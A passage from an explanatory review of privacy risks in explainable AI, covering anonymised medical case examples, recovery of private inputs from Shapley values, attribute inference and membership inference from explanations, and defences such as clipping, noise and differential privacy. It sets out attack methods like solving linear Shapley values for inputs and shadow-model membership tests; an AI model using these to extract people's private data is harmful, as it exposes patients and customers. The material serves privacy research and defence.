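*Anonymizing Medical Case-Based Explanations through Disentanglement* (Montenegro and Cardoso, 2023) presents a network designed to meet all three requirements. The network encodes a picture as three lists of numbers, one for identity features, one for medical features, and one for everything else needed to rebuild the picture. During training, one classifier learns to recognise the patient from the identity list, and another learns to recognise the disease from the medical list. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the three lists, and a further network, which learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, pushes the decoder towards realistic results.

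The identity list could still contain information about the disease, so training also includes a swap. The software takes a picture of patient A and replaces its identity list with that of patient B, who has a different diagnosis. It generates a new picture G from the mixture, then works out G's three lists. The penalty for this swap is

$$\big(E_{\text{id}}(B)-E_{\text{id}}(G)\big)^2+\big(E_{\text{med}}(A)-E_{\text{med}}(G)\big)^2+\big(E_{\text{rest}}(A)-E_{\text{rest}}(G)\big)^2$$

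where $E$ stands for the list that the network extracts. Suppose each list is a single number, with A described as (3, 1, 5) and B as (8, 0, 2). The decoder receives (8, 1, 5). If G comes back as (8, 0.6, 5), the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16, because changing the identity weakened the disease. Training does the same with the other two lists and makes the total penalty as small as possible.

To anonymise a picture, the software replaces the patient's identity with one that belongs to nobody. A second, smaller network learns what real identity lists look like and generates new ones at random. For X-rays and faces, its training penalises new lists that are too close to those of the original patient or other patients in the training data. For irises, it favours lists that make the identity classifier's output as uncertain as possible. The decoder then combines the synthetic identity with the original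 medical list and the list of everything else.

### How much identity and disease remained

Montenegro and Cardoso used the iris photographs again, along with 8,849 celebrity faces and 6,500 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. The medical task was to detect glaucoma in the irises and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the X-rays. For the faces, smiling stood in for a disease.

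| Pictures | Person recognised before | Person recognised after | Condition judged correctly before | Condition judged correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77.2% | 10.6% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Irises | 81.8% | 0.6% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Faces | 93.3% | 14.8% | 93.8% | 91.6% |

The match rates for altered X-rays and faces need to be compared with those for images of different people. When the researchers paired unaltered X-rays from different patients, the network wrongly reported a match 14.0% of the time. An altered X-ray therefore resembled the original patient's X-ray no more than a stranger's would, at least to this network. For faces, the false match rate was 2.2%, so the 14.8% match rate after anonymisation suggests that some likeness remained.

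The new method did better overall than the group's earlier ones. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Case-Based Explanations*, by Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso, had already separated identity from disease using a different training method. On chest X-rays, that network left 29.9% of patients recognisable and allowed a correct diagnosis 74.4% of the time. On irises, it hid the original patient slightly better than the new method, but glaucoma detection fell to 61.5%, worse than always answering "no glaucoma". Another of their networks used heatmaps to find the diseased area and copied it into the altered picture, keeping it in the same position even when the anatomy around it had changed. Glaucoma detection with that network was 79.7%.

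Most of the improvement seems to come from the better separation of identity and disease rather than from the synthetic identities. When Montenegro and Cardoso instead averaged the identity lists of all the iris patients, 2.1% of the originals were recognisable and glaucoma detection was 91.2%. They still prefer synthetic identities because an average draws on real patients, which is risky when it includes only a few.

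### What a stronger recogniser might find

These results depend on which network is used to recognise the patient. For X-rays and faces, the test seems to have used the same recognition network that the anonymiser was trained to evade. That network was also fairly weak. It wrongly matched 14.0% of X-ray pairs from different patients, compared with 1.8% for the network by Packhäuser and colleagues.

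A better recogniser could also use details that the anonymiser never treated as identity. The identity list only has to contain enough to tell the training patients apart. For example, the shape of a rib might end up in the list of everything else, which the decoder reuses unchanged. The swap penalty might not detect this, because it uses the same network to measure identity. In a harder test, an attacker would anonymise X-rays of known patients and train a new recogniser on the results.

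Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantics versus Identity*, partly addressed this by using one recognition network for training and a different type for testing. Their software blanks out the regions of a scan that contribute most to identity, then fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. A filter removes the identity-related part of the medical features produced by a large pretrained network, and the remaining features guide the diffusion model. The researchers estimate that the removed part made up about 44% of the information in the features for X-rays and 55% for retinal photographs.

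An operator can choose how much to blank out. At a setting where the test network found the right patient for 10% of X-rays, the AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.872 with the original images to 0.861 on CheXpert, and from 0.848 to 0.737 on Chest-XRay, another collection. The decline was larger for outlining diseased areas. At a similar privacy setting, overlap with the correct outlines fell from 53% to 28%. This matters for an explanation because the doctor needs to see the disease in the right place. Tian and colleagues say that doctors must use the original images for clinical decisions.

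### When the disease identifies the patient

A rare disease can identify a patient even if the anonymiser works perfectly. Suppose a hospital has treated 3,000 people with fluid around the lungs and one person with an unusual lung disease. An anonymised example of the common condition could come from any of the 3,000, but an example of the unusual disease could only come from one person. A colleague or relative who knows about the illness could identify that patient without recognition software. Replacing the identity features cannot solve this problem because the explanation has to keep the signs of disease.

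Rare features are also hard to reproduce. Montenegro and Cardoso's network had difficulty rebuilding glasses, which appeared in only 305 training pictures. A rare sign of disease might disappear too, and the example would then explain nothing, even though it protected the patient. A hospital could refuse to show examples of conditions that only a few of its patients have had, but doctors may need examples most in those cases.

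### Examples that show no real patient

Other researchers generate the whole example instead of altering a real scan. Latorre and colleagues did this for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images, so a doctor at one hospital cannot look up similar cases at another. The researchers treated three public X-ray collections as separate hospitals and trained a diffusion model on each. For each of five test X-rays, their software retrieved nine synthetic examples. A radiologist who ranked them by similarity did not notice that they were artificial, though their quality seemed mediocre. The team used differential privacy to train the diagnostic model but not the image generators, and left open whether the synthetic images reveal identities.

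For *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations* (2024), Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues generated 1,000 chest X-rays and checked whether any could be matched to a patient in the training data. They found the most similar training X-ray for each image and used a recognition network to estimate how likely the two were to show the same patient. They removed the 161 images that the network rated as more likely than not to match. A radiologist agreed with the intended diagnosis for 71% of the synthetic images and 76% of the real ones, and found both about equally relevant as examples. But the network missed about 9% of true matches between real X-rays, so some recognisable images may have passed the check. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove anonymity. Differential privacy could provide a formal guarantee, but they say that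 methods using it struggle to produce images larger than 32 × 32 pixels.

In a larger test, *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) gave 11 image generators the descriptions of 2,000 training X-rays. Each generator produced ten images per description, and the researchers kept the one that a recognition network rated most similar to the original patient. Depending on the generator, 10% to 25% of patients had an image above the threshold for high risk. Synthetic X-rays with disease were riskier than healthy ones, which matters because an example usually has to show disease.

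Dutt and colleagues also go too far in concluding that an average synthetic image is about as identifiable as a real scan. The average similarity score was as high as 0.57 for synthetic images, close to the 0.59 for two real X-rays of the same patient, but the synthetic score came from the best of ten attempts. The comparison also lacks a score for real X-rays of different patients, so it is hard to tell how much likeness 0.57 represents.

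Whether synthetic scans can reveal training patients was still an open question in late 2026. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026) describes a research competition, now in its fourth edition, on detecting traces of training patients in synthetic scans. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) reports no direct copies among 38,000 synthetic CT images, though an image can resemble a patient without being a copy. A classifier trained on synthetic images of this kind was almost as accurate as one trained on real scans.

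A synthetic case also has no medical history. A doctor can check what later happened to a real patient, but a synthetic X-ray comes only with the diagnosis it was generated to show.

A counterfactual explanation could avoid showing another patient's body by changing the disease in the scan being explained. Montenegro and Cardoso's network can do this by replacing the medical list and keeping the identity list. On chest X-rays, the resulting images showed the intended condition 73.4% of the time, and their recognition network still identified the original patient every time. Identifying the original patient does little harm if only that patient or their doctor sees the image. In these tests, however, the replacement medical features came from another patient, so a rare disease could still identify that other patient.

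## Private inputs recovered from Shapley values

Many health and behavioural models score a person using measurements such as age, heart rate and hours of sleep. A common way to explain a score is to give each measurement a Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the score. With the simplest models, a reader can calculate the measurements from their Shapley values, so leaving the measurements out of a report does not keep them private.

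### Working backwards from a linear model

In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight $w_i$ times the difference between the person's value $x_i$ and the average $\bar{x}_i$:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Suppose an insurer's model adds 0.02 to a risk score for each heartbeat a minute, and the average customer has a resting heart rate of 70. A customer's report gives heart rate a Shapley value of 0.3. Solving for the heart rate gives

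$$x_i = \bar{x}_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i} = 70 + \frac{0.3}{0.02} = 85$$

An outsider who doesn't know the weight or the average can find both with two queries. If they submit a heart rate of 60 and get a Shapley value of −0.2, then submit 80 and get 0.2, the line through these points has a slope of 0.02, which is the weight, and crosses zero at 70, which is the average.

Toma and Kikuchi prove in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics* that this kind of recovery is exact. To calculate a Shapley value, the software starts from a reference person and swaps in the real person's features one at a time. In a linear model, swapping in the heart rate changes the score by the same amount whichever features are already in place. The Shapley value is the average change over all the orders, so it equals that amount and depends only on the heart rate. An attacker with more records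 than the model has features can find the reverse formula exactly by ordinary least squares. For a model with 14 features, 15 suitable records are enough. As with gradient times input, only features with a weight of zero stay hidden.

Rounding Shapley values limits how precisely the inputs can be recovered. A value of 0.3, rounded to one decimal place, could come from any heart rate between about 82.5 and 87.5. Noise has a similar effect, which Toma and Kikuchi test in a later paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations* (2024).

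### Why complex models allow only estimates

The proof fails when a feature's contribution is not linear. Suppose a decision tree adds 0.3 to the score of anyone whose heart rate is above 80, and the reference person's heart rate is below 80. Heart rates of 85 and 120 both get a Shapley value of 0.3, so the reader learns only that the rate is above 80.

It also fails when features interact. If the tree adds the 0.3 only for people who are also over 60, and the reference person is younger, then the feature that enters second gets the credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.15. The value for heart rate therefore depends on age too. A 50-year-old with a heart rate of 85 gets zero for heart rate, as does a 70-year-old with a rate of 65.

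The attacker also has to choose a suitable method. In a test with five training records, Toma and Kikuchi used a linear attack to recover the inputs of a linear model perfectly. A decision-tree attack on the same model was off by 1.00 on average, about as much as the features typically vary. In larger tests on three public data sets, linear models were the most exposed of five types. Even for linear models, some error remained when the attacker had few records, because the software estimated the Shapley values from a sample of orders instead of calculating them exactly.

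### Recovering records from commercial explanation tools

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tried to recover inputs from explanations of more complex models. They trained their own models on public data, deployed them on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and ran IBM's explanation package on their own computers. The six real data sets included hospital records of people with diabetes, credit-card histories and census records. The team assumed that the attacker sees a report with Shapley values but no measurements, as in a Google demonstration. Demonstrations by IBM and the SHAP library also showed the measurements, so an attacker would not need to infer them.

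Their first attacker has records of other people similar to the target. Like the attacker who rebuilt faces from heatmaps, this one submits them and trains a network to recover the inputs from the explanations. With 100 queries, the estimates were rough, off by an average of about 10% of a feature's range. That would be 16 beats a minute for a heart rate that ranges from 40 to 200 in the data.

The recovered values are still much better than blind guesses. On census records and a neural network, their average error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for values drawn at random from the attacker's data. Always guessing the median would do better than random draws, but its average error would be at least half theirs, or 0.097 here, which is still higher than the attack's. The same attack was less successful on two other explanation methods, where guessing the median might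 have done as well. Its error was 0.153 for DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input, and 0.188 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one near the person's record.

The second attacker has no data about people. They send random records to the service, look for those whose Shapley value for heart rate is close to the target's, and average the heart rates in those records. If the matching heart rates are spread over more than 40% of the possible range, the attacker gives up on that feature. This method treats the model as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so it works best when interactions between features are weak.

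Luo and colleagues report that with 100 queries, the second attacker recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14% of the range. Their "success rate" counts every feature the attacker estimated, regardless of accuracy. The table shows this rate for two of the data sets.

| Type of model | Diabetes records, 100 queries | Diabetes records, 1,600 queries | Credit records, 100 queries | Credit records, 1,600 queries |
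|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 39% | 83% | 59% | 80% |
| Support vector machine | 38% | 70% | 56% | 96% |
| Random forest | 28% | 45% | 45% | 59% |
| Boosted decision trees | 32% | 54% | 47% | 75% |

### The most exposed features and models

Features that strongly influence the score are the easiest to recover. In the credit data, the feature most closely correlated with the neural network's output had an average error of 0.064 under the first attack, compared with 0.281 for a feature with almost no correlation.

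The reason is that the software's estimates contain random error. When a feature matters, its Shapley value varies a lot between people, and the error is small by comparison. Luo and colleagues estimate the information that a Shapley value carries about its feature, in bits, as

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the Shapley values and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the error. If the first is 16 times the second, the value carries two bits, enough to place the person in one of four equally likely groups. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions and ignores the influence of other features, so it is only a rough guide.

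This makes it hard to prevent the leak by reporting fewer Shapley values. When Luo and colleagues released the values for only the most important fifth of the census features, the attacker recovered fewer features but did so more accurately, with an average error of 0.082 instead of 0.091. In a model that predicts diabetes, the most important features are likely to include blood sugar and weight, which a patient may well want to keep private.

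Neural networks and support vector machines were generally more vulnerable to the attacks than random forests and boosted trees, which combine 100 decision trees and have more jagged boundaries. A smoother model helps the attacker because it gives similar inputs similar explanations. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to reduce memorisation, generally made the attacks more accurate, apparently because it smooths the model.

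Toma and Kikuchi's proof has no equivalent for these models. Luo and colleagues withdrew a theorem from their paper after finding an error in its proof. They now rely on the observation that no two records in their experiments produced the same set of Shapley values. The attacks and their results did not depend on the theorem.

The attack does not rely on the model having memorized its training data, which also fits the dropout result. The software computes an explanation from the record it has just received, whether or not that record was in the training data. Luo and colleagues tested their attacks on the fifth of each data set that neither the model nor the attacker had trained on. A new customer of the insurer is therefore as exposed as the people whose records were used to train the model.

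### Kettles, televisions and household routines

A series of explanations over time can reveal behaviour as well as measurements. In *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast the electricity use of three British houses from their appliances' hourly consumption. They drew heatmaps of the Shapley values by appliance and hour. The ordinary model's heatmap showed strong, repeated patterns for the kettle, fridge-freezer and television in the evening.

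Someone with this heatmap could guess when the residents are at home and when they go to bed. The explanation exposes everyone in the house, including people who never agreed to the energy service. However, Sharma and colleagues did not test whether anyone could make these guesses accurately. A forecast of total electricity use may also reveal when people are at home, so the main information the explanation adds is probably which appliances they use.

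The team proposes training the model to spread its Shapley values more evenly over the inputs. They measure the spread by entropy, which is highest when all the values are equally large. In one house, this raised entropy from 5.34 to 6.22 and the average forecasting error from 0.113 to 0.126. But an even spread does not by itself hide the inputs. If a linear model gives three appliances Shapley values of 0.3 each, entropy is at its maximum, yet a reader who knows the model's weights and the average inputs can still calculate how much power each appliance used.

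### Inferring race and sex

In attribute inference, an attacker deduces one sensitive trait rather than the whole record. If the trait is one of the model's inputs, the explanation includes a Shapley value for it, and the sign of that value can be enough to reveal the trait. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.5 to a trait that 30% of people have. The trait's Shapley value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 for people who have it and 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15 for people who don't.

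In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested attribute inference on neural networks trained on four public data sets. The networks predicted income from 48,842 US census records, reoffending by 10,000 defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), the grades of 21,790 law students, and credit decisions for 30,000 people. They used four explanation methods, including GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. For each method, they trained a classifier to guess race or sex from the explanations, then tested it on people not in its training data.

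They ran the experiment with race and sex among the model's inputs and again after removing them. The table shows the F1 scores and their range across the four explanation methods. For comparison, it includes attacks that Aalmoes and colleagues ran in the same experimental setting using only the model's predictions. It omits the race results for the credit data because the public version of that data set has no race column, so it is unclear what those results measure.

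| Data and trait | Trait kept: explanations | Trait kept: predictions | Trait removed: explanations | Trait removed: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 |
| Census, sex | 0.91–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.95–1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.95–0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Law students, race | 0.93–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 |
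| Law students, sex | 0.56–0.99 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 |
| Credit, sex | 0.73–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 |

When the model used the trait, explanations often revealed much more than predictions. For race in the COMPAS data, the score was 0.69 with predictions and at least 0.95 with explanations. When the trait had been removed, only the census data showed a consistent advantage for explanations, of at most 0.05. These figures hardly support Duddu and Boutet's conclusion that explanations are the stronger source in that case too.

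Many of the scores also make the attacks look more successful than they are. About 60% of the people in the credit data are women, so labelling everyone a woman would give an F1 score of 0.75, slightly higher than any attack on explanations achieved. An attack can therefore score highly by recognising the majority, while the people most at risk from exposure may be in the minority.

### How other features stand in for a missing trait

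In the census data, a person's role in the family is an obvious proxy for sex, because its entries include "husband" and "wife". If a model receives this column but not sex, its explanation will still include a Shapley value for the family role. An attacker who can recover "wife" from that value also learns the person's sex.

Proxies are often weaker than this. Occupation and weekly working hours each reveal only a little about someone's sex, but a classifier can combine them. Deleting the proxies as well may remove information that the model needs, and finding them all can be hard.

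If the model never received the trait, the software calculates the explanation entirely from the other features, including any proxies for the trait. Somebody who already has those features, such as the bank that collected them, can guess the trait from them directly. The explanation therefore mainly helps an outsider who has seen it but doesn't have the features.

### Whether attribute inference is ordinary guessing

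Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that many apparent leaks are only imputation. Imputation means filling in a missing value from known correlations, as statisticians do with incomplete surveys. If an attacker can guess a patient's ethnicity from the patient's age, hospital and treatment, a correct guess does not show that a model leaked it.

One study compared imputation with attacks on models trained on hospital and census records. For ethnicity in the hospital data, imputation was right 72% of the time, the same as always choosing the most common answer. The best attack using the model's predictions, which itself included imputation, was right 74% of the time.

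They then asked each attacker to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table shows the share of the 100 who were Hispanic, by how many similar records the attacker could learn from.

| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| The model's predictions | 60% | 42% | 33% |
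| The model's internal activity | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model made almost no difference when the attacker had 5,000 records, but access to its internal activity doubled the success rate when the attacker had only 50. The model had learned correlations from its large training set that the attacker could not learn from so few records. Explanations might reveal more than predictions, since many methods compute them from the model's internal workings, but Jayaraman and Evans did not test explanations.

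Duddu and Boutet anticipated the objection and answered that race and sex had very low correlations with the other features. This answer is insufficient because those correlations measure only straight-line relationships with one feature at a time, and a classifier can combine many features. In their own results, the correlation between race and the explanation's entry for race was also close to zero, yet a classifier given only that entry often identified race almost perfectly. The answer also conflicts with their account of proxies, which requires other features to carry information about the trait.

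Measuring the marginal leakage would answer the objection if the attacker without the explanation has the same background data and knows the same facts about the person. But a poor attack can hide the effect. When Duddu and Boutet gave their classifier both predictions and explanations, with sex removed from the census data, it scored 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.80 for predictions alone in the earlier study. Extra information cannot in principle make a trait harder to infer, so the classifier must have used it poorly.

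None of these studies made the full comparison. Duddu and Boutet came closest by comparing explanations with predictions, but they did not include an attacker who guesses from the person's other features. Luo and colleagues compared their attacks only with random guesses and did not test what the prediction alone reveals. The objection is weaker for Luo and colleagues' results on important features, and it does not apply to the linear case. An attacker might guess from correlations that a customer of a certain age has a heart rate of around 70, but would need the Shapley value to learn that this customer's is 85.

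Even an ordinary guess can harm someone if it is right. Jayaraman and Evans agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about individuals more accurate, whether or not their records were in the training data. The comparison still matters for choosing a remedy. A company can protect a customer's heart rate by withholding or coarsening its Shapley value, but this will not stop anyone from inferring a trait from the customer's job and family role.

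## Training-data membership and tests of protective measures

A Shapley value can expose the person whose record a model has just scored. Explanations can also expose people whose records were used to train the model, even if they have never used the system. Most tests of protective measures concern these training records.

### What membership reveals about a patient

Membership inference means deducing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and submits it to the model, so the attack reveals only where the record has been used. That can be enough to reveal a diagnosis, as in the earlier example of the HIV clinic. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the similar example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a particular disease. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*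 (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study of people with certain heart conditions.

How much membership reveals depends on who else is in the training data. If a clinic trained its model on 500 patients and 500 healthy volunteers, someone known to be in the data has a 50% chance of having the disease, which for a rare disease is far higher than the rate in the population. If the record being tested already states the diagnosis, the attacker learns nothing new about the person's health. The most worrying cases involve records that look harmless by themselves, such as a recording of someone's walk that a specialist clinic used for training.

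### Why explanations differ for training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attribution map can reveal membership. Their simplest attack reduces the map to one number, its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average of the map's $n$ scores. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

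This works because training moves a model's decision boundary away from the training records, which usually makes the model more confident about them. When a model is confident, a small change in the input hardly affects its output, so the gradients are small and vary little.

Suppose a model with weights (2, −1, 0) converts its total into a probability $p$ using the usual S-shaped curve. Its gradient map is then $p(1-p)$ times the weights. For someone with a probability of 0.5, the map is (0.5, −0.25, 0), with a variance of 0.29. For someone with a probability of 0.98, the map is about (0.04, −0.02, 0), with a variance of 0.002. The attacker would guess that only the second person was in the training data. That guess could be wrong, because a model can also be confident about a new person whose case is easy.

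The attacker chooses the threshold by training a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records were used to train the shadow model, they can check which threshold best separates those records from others. With three shadow models, the attack worked almost as well as with the ideal threshold.

The table shows where the attack beat random guessing.

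| Data | Features per record | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures of 100 kinds of object) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Hospital records of people with diabetes | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |

The diabetes model behaved almost the same on training records as on new ones, so the attacker had little to detect. The image model had memorised a great deal, but the variance of its gradients fluctuated too much between images for a single threshold to identify those used in training.

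Shokri and colleagues also gave the attacker the model's loss, which measures its error on a record. They found no evidence that an explanation revealed anything more to an attacker who knew the loss. But calculating the loss requires the correct answer and the model's scores, and some services return only a decision and an explanation.

### Explanations built from training records

Explanations that show training records reveal far more than attribution maps. Shokri and colleagues tested software that explains a decision by listing the training records that influenced it most. When the decision was about a training record, that record often appeared in the list. When the data had many features, an attacker could recover almost the entire training set. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

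Müssener and colleagues attacked seven common explanation methods. They found all seven open to membership inference, meaning that their attacks did better than random guessing, and recovered training records from four. Some of the attacks are very simple. For example, if the software explains a decision by showing the most similar training records, an attacker can submit a record and check whether it is among those shown.

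Another method draws a line for each person in the training data. In a plot for age, a patient's line shows how their predicted risk of heart disease would change with age. A plot for blood pressure has a similar line. Both lines must pass through the patient's actual predicted risk. If each line reaches that value only once, an attacker who can tell which lines belong to the same patient can read off the patient's real age and blood pressure.

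### Attacks guided by explanations

In 2024 Liu and colleagues used attribution maps in an attack that infers whether a picture was in a model's training data. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack alters the pixels that the map ranks highest or lowest and records how the model's confidence falls. A classifier then uses the recorded confidence curve to make the inference. On CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 for seven explanation methods.

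The AUC does not show how much risk the explanations add, because a version of the attack that did not use them also did well. That version divided pictures into segments and altered those instead.

Counterfactual explanations offer another clue to whether a record was in the training data. Training moves the decision boundary away from training records, so these records should need larger changes before the decision flips. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this and reached an AUC of 0.679 on one set of credit records, but several tests on census and diabetes data were close to random guessing.

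Ezzeddine and colleagues reported a larger effect with brain-signal data. Their attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them. If nothing else changed, the marginal leakage was 19 percentage points. Oksuz and colleagues treat this as evidence that counterfactuals can increase leakage, but warn against ranking the attack above others because its test followed a different procedure.

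### Why average accuracy can mislead

An accuracy of 77% does not show whether the attacker can be sure about anyone. Suppose an insurer has the records of 100,000 people, including 1,000 patients whose data a clinic used to train a model. Suppose also that an attack correctly flags 90% of these patients and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 900 patients and 9,900 other people, so only one in 12 of the people it flags is a patient.

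A more cautious attack recognises only 5% of the patients but wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 50 patients and 99 other people, so about one in three of those flagged is a patient. In a test with equal numbers of patients and others, it would be right only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for the other attack, but the people it flags are much more likely to be patients. Recent studies therefore report the share of training records an attack finds when its false-positive rate is very low, often 0.1%.

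Huang and colleagues trained many shadow models, some with a particular record and some without it, and checked which group's explanations the target model's explanation resembled. On CIFAR-10, the older variance threshold found 0.12% of training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no better than guessing. An attack that added up the absolute values of the attributions found 9.3%. On photographs of food it found about 20%, although the results varied widely.

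The same attack outperformed a comparable loss-based attack, which found 5.4%. This result casts some doubt on the earlier finding that explanations reveal nothing beyond the loss, although Huang and colleagues did not combine the two signals.

Averages also hide differences between people. Oksuz and colleagues note that unusual records repeatedly leak more information than typical ones. A patient with a rare disease may therefore be easy to identify even if the attack fails on most other patients.

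### Fifteen explanation methods under attack

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) measured membership leakage from 15 explanation methods and then tried to reduce it. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of German traffic signs, not faces, medical scans or health records. Their attacker trains a shadow model, trains a classifier to recognise explanations of the shadow model's training images, and applies the classifier to the target model's explanations. The classifier does not receive the target model's predictions.

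The attacker has considerable advantages. In the main test, the shadow model trained on pictures that the target had also trained on, and the researchers ran the attack from 20 random starting points and reported the best result. When they used separate training pictures for CIFAR-10, the share of training pictures found with LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%. For some other methods, it hardly changed or rose.

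The attack also worked well only when the classifier's examples of non-members came from a different kind of data than the training pictures. When both came from the same kind of data, the attack found at most 0.52% of the training pictures in a test of seven methods. The traffic-sign results call for further caution because that test had only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% amounts to one or two pictures.

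Ben Hmida and colleagues identify three main causes of leakage. Some explanations are sparse, giving most of the credit to a few parts of the picture. Some contain extreme gradient values. Some are sensitive, changing a lot when the picture changes slightly. These properties can create patterns that differ between training pictures and new ones.

It is less clear whether overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than new ones, increases leakage. When Ben Hmida and colleagues improved their CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new pictures from 45% to 80%, leakage changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points for six of seven methods. For the seventh, a variant of Grad-CAM, it fell from 18.0% to 6.1%. Shokri and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attacks worked better on more overfitted models. A model with good test results may therefore still have unsafe explanations.

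### Clipping, masking and noise

For five of the 15 methods, including the plain gradient and gradient times input, Ben Hmida and colleagues altered the finished map in three steps. Suppose the map is (5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.05).

Clipping caps extreme values, so a maximum of 2 changes the map to (2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.05). Masking then sets weak values to zero, so a threshold of 0.1 gives (2, 0.8, 0.3, 0). Finally, random noise shifts every number a little, perhaps to (1.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The largest contribution is still recognisable, but the attacker learns less from the exact values.

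For the other ten methods, the researchers adjusted each method's own settings instead. For example, their SHAP software divides a picture into patches and explains each patch as a whole. Using fewer patches reduces leakage but makes the explanation less precise. For every method, the researchers ran an automatic search for settings that combined low leakage with high utility.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-100 training images correctly identified as training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. ProtoDash explains a decision with representative examples, and Anchors looks for parts of the image that are enough to keep the decision the same. The last column is for a model trained with differential privacy.

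| Explanation method | Default settings | After the adjustments | After private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |
| Gradient times input | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Plain gradient | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.4% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| SHAP | 11.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 6.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In their summary, Ben Hmida and colleagues put the reduction in leakage at 46.5% to 95%, but their detailed results range from 54% to 100%. The adjustments reduced leakage for every method on every data set, though Anchors still revealed a fifth of the training pictures on CIFAR-100.

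### What the loss of utility measures

Explanation utility fell in eight combinations of method and data set, by up to 8.4%. The reported maximum loss of 3.3% matches the average loss across these eight. Utility improved in most of the other combinations.

The improvement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers defined utility as stability. They measured how much an explanation $E$ can change when the input $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$:

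$$S = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x)\rVert$$

A smaller $S$ counts as higher utility. However, a blank heatmap explains nothing but would get a perfect score, because it never changes. The team also considered measuring how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, but dropped this measure because its values differed greatly between methods.

In a test on traffic signs, masking alone reduced leakage from the plain gradient from 5.5% to zero but made the explanations 114% less stable. Noise alone reduced leakage to 0.13% and apparently made the explanations 88% more stable. Ben Hmida and colleagues explain that the added noise counteracts the small changes used to test stability. Adding noise is unlikely to make a heatmap more useful to someone who has to interpret it, such as a doctor.

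The 3.3% figure therefore does not show that a doctor or patient could still understand the decision. A hospital would need to test whether readers of the altered heatmaps can still find the diseased area and notice when the model is wrong.

If the service generates new noise for every request, an attacker can also request the same explanation 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise to about a tenth. The service can prevent this by returning the same noisy explanation each time, but the attacker might still derive an explanation from the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues criticise tests of altered explanations for often using an attacker who does not adapt in these ways.

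### What differential privacy guarantees

The adjustments in *DeepLeak* reduce the success of known attacks, whereas differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one training record. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ by one person's record. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

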